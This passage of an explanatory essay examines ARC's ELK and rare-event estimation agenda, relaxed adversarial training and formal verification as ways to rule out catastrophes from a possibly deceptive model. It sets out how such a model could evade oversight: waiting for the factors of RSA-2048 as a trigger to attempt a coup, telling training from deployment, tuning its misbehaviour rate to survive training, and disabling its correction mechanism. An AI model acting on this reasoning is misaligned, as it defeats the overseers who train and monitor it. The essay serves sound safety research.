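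ARC's "train and explain" algorithm would revise the explanation π as training changed M's weights. ARC limits the length of π partly so that each update takes about as long as updating M. If researchers could build a reporter the same way, they could update it as M changed instead of starting again each time. No one has done this for a reporter or for a realistic trained network.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests using saved versions of M as overseers. If the trainers trust the version from 1,000 steps ago, they can use it, with human help, to examine the current one. This works only if M can't become both deceptive and able to fool that earlier version within 1,000 steps. When the overseer finds a problem, the trainers can look for where it began with a binary search through the saved versions, which takes about ten checks for 1,024 versions. They then resume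 training from just before that point, with a correction. The search would miss a problem that was present from the beginning.

### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Even an honest reporter can comment only on inputs that somebody gives to the model. Christiano's factoring example is designed so that nobody can supply the important input. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, that is the product of two primes. A computer can check almost instantly whether two numbers multiply to give RSA-2048, but no method that people can currently carry out would find the two primes. Similarly, most people can check that 53 × 61 = 3,233 much faster than they can factor 3,233.

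M behaves well until it sees the two factors. Somebody will probably find and publish them one day, and M will then attempt a coup.

Random sampling won't find this failure. Even if D consisted entirely of random primes of the right size, the chance that a given prime was one of the two factors would be about one in 10³⁰⁵. An intelligent adversary could read M's weights, understand the rule completely, and warn the trainers about it, but it still couldn't write down the input. Importance sampling fails for the same reason.

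Estimating the probability on a constructed distribution doesn't help much either. A perfect estimator would give a risk of about 10⁻³⁰⁵ on random primes, and training to reduce so small a number would have no noticeable effect on M. But this estimate has almost nothing to do with the risk during use, which is 1% if there is a 1% chance that M will receive the factors.

Other triggers cause different difficulties.

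| What M waits for | Can the trainers produce it? |
|---|---|
| A date after training ends | Yes, by faking the date, unless M notices |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | No, although they exist |
| A text whose SHA-512 code is all zeros | No, and nobody has proved that one exists |
| Events that M has predicted using principles unknown to people | Only if they learn what M expects |

The Alignment Research Center wants D to be flexible enough to include distributions that no computer can feasibly sample from, such as "the factors of RSA-2048, followed by an ordinary request". This phrase describes a definite input even though nobody can write it out. An estimator could infer that the two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, so M's test succeeds and M attempts a coup. The estimated risk would then be 1, giving the trainers a strong signal to correct M.

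This might work in the simplest case, where one activation inside M records whether the factors have appeared. The trainers could set that activation to "yes" themselves and see what M does. But M might carry out the test in a scrambled form, with no single activation to change. Working out whether a complicated piece of a network is equivalent to a simple multiplication can take an enormous amount of computation. Changing activations can also produce false alarms. A harmless M might contain a part that predicts what a hostile AI would do, and an adversary with too much control over M's internals could make M act on those predictions.

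The adversary also has to find the right description. If the trainers already suspected the factors of RSA-2048, they could easily screen every incoming message for them, but it is hard to discover which of countless possible signals would trigger M's betrayal. Christiano has given a reason to think that M would contain some evidence of the signal. Training makes a model intelligent only by improving what it does on training inputs, so a part of M that did nothing in training couldn't have become intelligent. An intelligent betrayal would probably have to use parts that were active in training, and M would be checking for its signal all along. That makes searching M's internals more promising than searching its inputs, though the check might be small and easy to overlook.

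A runtime filter avoids much of the problem, because C can examine M's action on the day the factors arrive. Matolcsi notes that mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't have this difficulty either. The trainers need to solve the problem only if they want to deploy M without such checks, as ARC's scenario assumes. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need more sophisticated estimates, but he knew of no proposed solution.

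### Is the plan circular?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a deceptive system that predicts the future from obscure sociological principles and waits for the right moment. For cases like this, ARC hopes to build M's own expectations about its inputs into the estimate. If the trainers could extract M's forecast, they wouldn't have to discover the principles themselves.

Matolcsi objects that this leads back to the original ELK problem. A scheming model that plans strategically has some estimate, perhaps implicit, of how likely its signal is to appear. Getting that estimate from a model that conceals it is much the same problem as getting the model to reveal the colour of a ball. He also doesn't see how following probability distributions through a network would help, since the information exists when M makes its plan, not in the distribution that the plan is about.

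Whether this makes the plan circular depends on the order of the steps. In the four-step proposal, people solve ELK before they train M. They can then use the reporter both to define C and to find out which situations M predicts, which isn't circular. The objection would be much more serious if ARC needed good estimates of rare events to solve ELK and also needed ELK to make those estimates. Some of ARC's work does suggest this dependence, because ARC hopes to protect the vault's sensors by estimating how often M would tamper with them.

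ARC may have a way to avoid that circularity. It hopes to run a parallel process that would collect information about M during training instead of questioning M afterwards, so the estimates wouldn't depend on a previous solution to ELK. But Matolcsi reports that after a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process "knows" about a rare event. Until somebody makes that precise, it is hard to say whether ARC's proposal avoids the circularity.

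Even in the non-circular order, finding the trigger requires more of ELK than defining C does. To define C, the reporter has to predict what will happen to the diamond if the vault carries out a given plan. To find the trigger, the owner has to ask something like "is there anything that would make you help a thief?" M may have no belief about this, even though the answer is a fact about M. A person can have a violent temper without knowing what will set it off. Similarly, a network could contain a simple test for the factors without representing anywhere that it will rebel when the test succeeds.

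*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is more hopeful about triggers that M does understand. An overseer only has to consider events that M can recognise and that affect M's behaviour. An overseer made up of people working with several copies of M should know about any signal that M knows about, but the copies have to cooperate, and all of them might be deceptive. The post also describes a model that isn't deceptive yet but would become so if it had more time to think. An honest reporter would correctly say that this model has no plan to betray anyone, so the owner would have to keep asking after deployment.

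ELK therefore makes the training problem easier but doesn't remove it. It could reveal a plan M had already formed and a signal M expected to see, but not, by itself, what M would do in circumstances it had never considered.

### What "never" can mean

A promise that M will never cause a catastrophe could mean that if M takes n actions on inputs from D, the chance of any catastrophe is below some limit. For example, if the chance per action is at most 10⁻¹², the chance in a billion actions is at most about one in 1,000. This isn't literally "never", but people accept similar promises about dams and aircraft.

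A model that misbehaves at random shows how much evidence such a promise needs. Suppose M takes m actions in training and n in use, and behaves well with the same probability p each time. If it misbehaves once in training, the trainers catch it and remove the behaviour. A deceptive M that wants to misbehave at least once in use, without being caught first, will try to maximise

pᵐ(1 − pⁿ).

M's best choice of p satisfies pⁿ = m/(m + n), so its chance of misbehaving in use is n/(m + n). With a million training actions and a billion in use, M has a 99.3% chance of getting through training, and then almost certainly misbehaves. To reduce the chance of misbehaviour in use to 1%, the trainers would need 99 billion training actions. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* reaches almost the same figure for an M that isn't scheming, if the trainers start with no idea of its failure rate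 and see no failures in training.

That calculation assumes that M can't distinguish training from use. This assumption is very hard to satisfy, since even the date differs between the two. If M can distinguish them, its good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards, however many actions the trainers observe. The adversary's choice of D is meant to help with this, but the risk could still be high on distributions that the adversary didn't try.

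Trainers could also keep training M after deployment to correct new mistakes as the inputs change. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this for a method in which AIs argue about an answer. Continued training can keep the error rate below a limit during deployment, which may be enough where a few mistakes are acceptable, but it isn't enough for catastrophes. Christiano has described the harder case as a model whose mistake is deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it.

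The stronger meaning of "never" is that C(M(x)) = 0 for every possible input x. This would cover fog, hostile users and the factors of RSA-2048, because it doesn't depend on D. The loop would achieve this if the adversary could find every bad input. To establish it without checking each input, researchers would need a proof about M, which is called formal verification.

Christiano sees two large obstacles to this. Proving anything about a network that does interesting computation is extremely hard, and nobody knows how to write down the property to prove. The difficulty of the proof may depend on the network, so researchers could train M to be easy to verify. They might also need to prove only a simple property that M satisfies by a wide margin. To specify the property, he suggests using a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer. C could be that model, since it can be slow if it never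 runs in deployment.

A critic doubted that this suggestion would be computationally feasible, because most verification methods assume that the specification can be checked quickly and any number of times, whereas C might be a long investigation. Christiano replied that a somewhat slower specification should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. That seems fair if C takes twice as long as M, but it's harder to believe if C is several copies of GPT-5 searching for signs of a plot, because the proof would have to cover everything they might conclude.

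Even a complete proof that C(M(x)) = 0 on every input would guarantee only that M never produces an output that C counts as catastrophic. If C misses one kind of poison, M can still recommend that poison. ELK would help by bringing C closer to what people mean by a catastrophe, at least for the harms M predicts. A failure of either the proof or the ELK reporter would leave M able to cause a catastrophe.

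Nobody can yet offer the stronger guarantee for a powerful model, and the weaker one depends on a D that people have to guess. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes". People want an AI to reject a dangerous option the first time it really has one, but they can't safely test this by giving it one. Trainers who claim that M will never cause a catastrophe should therefore state which distribution they used, how many actions the claim covers, and what C can't detect.
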